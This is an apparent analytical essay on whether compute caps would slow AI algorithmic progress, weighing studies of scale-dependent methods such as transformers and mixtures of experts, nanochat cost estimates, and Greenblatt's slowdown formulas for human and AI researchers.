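The scale-dependent share could also be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, objects to treating mixtures of experts as equally useful at every scale. It cites the study by Krajewski and colleagues, from which it takes a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, and another that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP. The advantage grows with compute in both studies, but their estimates of its size differ widely. Even if the gain from mixtures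 of experts is kept at 2-fold, moving them into the scale-dependent group would raise that group's share from 88% to about 97%.

### Progress at a fixed amount of compute

If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, developers can appear to be inventing better methods when they are only training larger models. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives an example. Suppose the transformer beats the LSTM by some factor in 2018-sized models and by ten times that factor in 2025-sized ones. A field that adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only trained larger models would seem to have improved its algorithms tenfold by 2025. This apparent progress would stop under a cap that held compute constant.

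Gundlach and colleagues make the same point by changing the baseline. The efficiency of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary transformers, assuming a constant factor of 2 between the two kinds of transformer.

Methods might improve by about 17% a year at constant compute, if the factor of 2.6 for everything apart from the transformer and the scaling correction is spread over 2017 to 2023. Byrnes guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, beyond those two changes, have been worth less than a factor of 10, or at most about 30% a year. He writes that he is no expert and has never trained a language model. He first put the factor at 3 to 5, then raised it after readers listed methods that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, such as latent attention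 and Muon. One of Gundlach's co-authors replied that their study covers only inventions up to the first half of 2023.

Neither figure includes better data, so Byrnes looks at nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's program for training a small chatbot. The resulting model matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. Byrnes roughly divides the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for faster code and 8 for better data. He expects the gains from faster code to run out, because a chip cannot exceed 100% of its peak speed.

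Counting operations removes the effect of hardware prices. Karpathy's nanochat run takes three hours on eight H100s, or about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP at 30% utilisation. GPT-2 took 40 to 70 times as much, depending on the estimate, so the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8 a year through changes in data and methods together. This figure is useful because it comes from a finished model well within a small budget. However, nanochat trains on FineWeb-Edu, so part of the saving depended on the large model that graded pages for that corpus.

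GPT-4 took about 21,000 times as much compute as a cap of 10^21 FLOP would allow. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, the rate Barnett takes from earlier research, a permitted run could match GPT-4 after nine years. At a factor of 1.8 a year it would take 17 years, and at 1.3 it would take 38. All three estimates assume steady progress, which isn't guaranteed.

Forethought applies the slower rates to a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP and ban research on better algorithms, partly because of the threefold rate. It argues that if much of that rate came from growing compute, a limit on training runs would stay effective for longer than its designers expected, and the case for banning research would be weaker. This argument is persuasive for pretraining methods but weaker for data and post-training, where the same evidence does not exist.

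### Methods that look worse when small

Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, similarly divide inventions into compute-independent methods, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent methods, which give most of their benefit only at high compute. From published results, they put RoPE and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, in the first group, with gains of about 1.7 each. They put the transformer, mixtures of experts and sparse attention in the second, with larger gains.

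To test the division, they trained small copies of GPT-2 at two sizes for 50,000 steps and compared each method with a plain baseline. The gains below are in training compute:

| Method | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| RoPE | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
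| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

In multi-query attention, all heads share one set of keys and values. Multi-query attention and sparse attention both made the smaller model worse and roughly matched the baseline in the larger one. The methods that supposedly help at every scale lost about half of their combined gain when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to tell whether the gain would keep shrinking.

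The last column also conflicts with the losses in the same table. In the larger model, sparse attention ended at a loss of 3.418 and the baseline at 3.542. A method that ends with a lower loss must have reached the baseline's final loss sooner than the baseline did, so by the paper's definition its gain should be above 1. If the losses are right, sparse attention went from clearly harmful to clearly helpful between two models, both tiny by current standards. That would support the paper's main idea more strongly than the reported gains do.

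In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to compute-dependent methods and writes that they needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Validating them did take that much compute, but developing the transformer, one of these methods, did not, since five H100s could repeat all the experiments in its paper in about seven hours.

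### Discovering, recognising and benefiting

A laboratory under a compute cap would have to find a method, recognize that it is good, and be able to use it. With a cap of 10^21 FLOP per project, a laboratory could do all three for the transformer.

Discovering it took about 4% of that. Its advantage would also have been easy to recognise, because the LSTM already needed 7.9 times as much compute at a scale that takes one H100 only seconds. A small group could even have learned that the advantage grows with scale, since Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, using at most about 8 × 10^19 FLOP.

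A laboratory under the cap might still get much of the benefit of new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers gain far more from them than small ones do, but the small runs they consider are very small. Their fitted curves put the advantage of a well-sized 2017-style transformer over an LSTM at a factor of about 14 for a run of 10^16 FLOP, 60 at 10^18 and 600 at 10^21. Their own figure is about 1,300 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the scale of a notable 2023 model. If the extrapolation holds, a laboratory at the cap of 10^21 FLOP would get nearly half of that factor, but would miss the further growth at larger scales.

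Other methods would be easier to miss. Sanderson and colleagues report that earlier speech research found LSTMs more efficient than transformers at small scales, so a group that tested the transformer only on speech, with little compute, could have dropped it. Tuning can also hide a small early advantage. If careful tuning can double the speed of the old method, as it did for AdamW, a new method that is 10% better in small models looks like noise. Forethought points out that more compute makes such a method easier to recognise, since a badly built transformer today would still beat an LSTM by a wide margin.

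Josephson discusses Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress has not slowed even though few groups can run the largest ones. Josephson replies that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. These may be large enough to reveal a scale-dependent method without a full training run. A cap of five H100s would rule out most of these experiments, so progress at the leading companies is poor evidence that extrapolation would work under such a cap.

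Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods are harmful at every size below the cap. A capped laboratory would have little chance of finding these methods and no use for them while the cap lasted. They would matter later if governments relaxed the cap or somebody evaded it. In Forethought's example, a method that would save a factor of 3 if found today might save a factor of 100 if found when training runs are much larger. A long cap could therefore leave methods undiscovered that researchers would find quickly once they had more compute.

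Barnett expects that scarce compute would turn researchers towards methods that suit small systems. If so, they would have plenty to work on in exact rewrites and data selection. The combined gains from this work may still not match the gain from the transformer, the only change of that size in the period Gundlach and colleagues studied.

### Speed, and AI systems as researchers

A list of inventions that would have fitted under a cap leaves out how long they would have taken. With fewer chips, the transformer's inventors would have waited longer for each trial's result.

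Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has estimated the delay. He assumes that progress depends about equally on researchers and compute, so that

speed of progress ∝ labour^0.5 × compute^0.5

With the same researchers and a fifth of the compute, progress slows by a factor of the square root of 5, or about 2.2. An exponent slightly below one half, taken from a survey made for the *AI 2027* forecast, gives 2.0. Greenblatt settles on a factor of about two.

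The estimate changes if AI systems do the research, because they run on the same chips. Five times less compute then means fewer experiments and also fewer AI researchers at work. Greenblatt reduces the effect of the second loss, since many researchers in parallel get in each other's way. Halving its exponent gives

5^(0.25 + 0.5) ≈ 3.3

which he rounds up to 3.5 because having less compute might also make each AI researcher slower or less capable.

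These estimates are for modest cuts from current levels. A company that went from 2,000 H100s to five would have 400 times less compute, and the first formula would predict a 20-fold slowdown. Nobody knows whether the formula holds for a cut that large. The slowdown might be smaller, since the largest invention needed only eight GPUs, or larger, since none of the 2024 inventions in Barnett's catalogue stayed under the cap set at GPT-2's compute.

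Progress under automation could still be fast despite the larger slowdown, because Greenblatt compares automated research with less compute to automated research with more. Even after a 3.5-fold slowdown, AI researchers could be faster than the human teams behind all 36 of Barnett's entries. They could propose and screen far more ideas for each experiment, and they could write and check faster code with hardly any training runs. Past progress by human researchers is therefore a weak guide to progress under a cap if AI systems can already replace them.

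The scale-dependent pattern makes it harder to predict what small laboratories could still invent under a compute cap. Forethought notes that the pattern can be evidence for or against a software intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid run of algorithmic improvements by AI systems at constant compute. Past progress at constant compute was slower than people thought, which suggests that AI systems would find fewer improvements. But if larger training runs make new kinds of improvement possible, AI systems that start with much more compute than anyone had before might find many that nobody has been able to look for. A cap of 10^21 FLOP per project would prevent those discoveries, but a cap of 10^24 FLOP per run might not.

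A limit on the size of each training run would let a company use all its chips to run thousands of AI researchers, each testing ideas in runs below the limit. Barnett's hardware cap, by contrast, counts every AI chip an actor holds, so it would limit the compute for both the AI researchers and their experiments.
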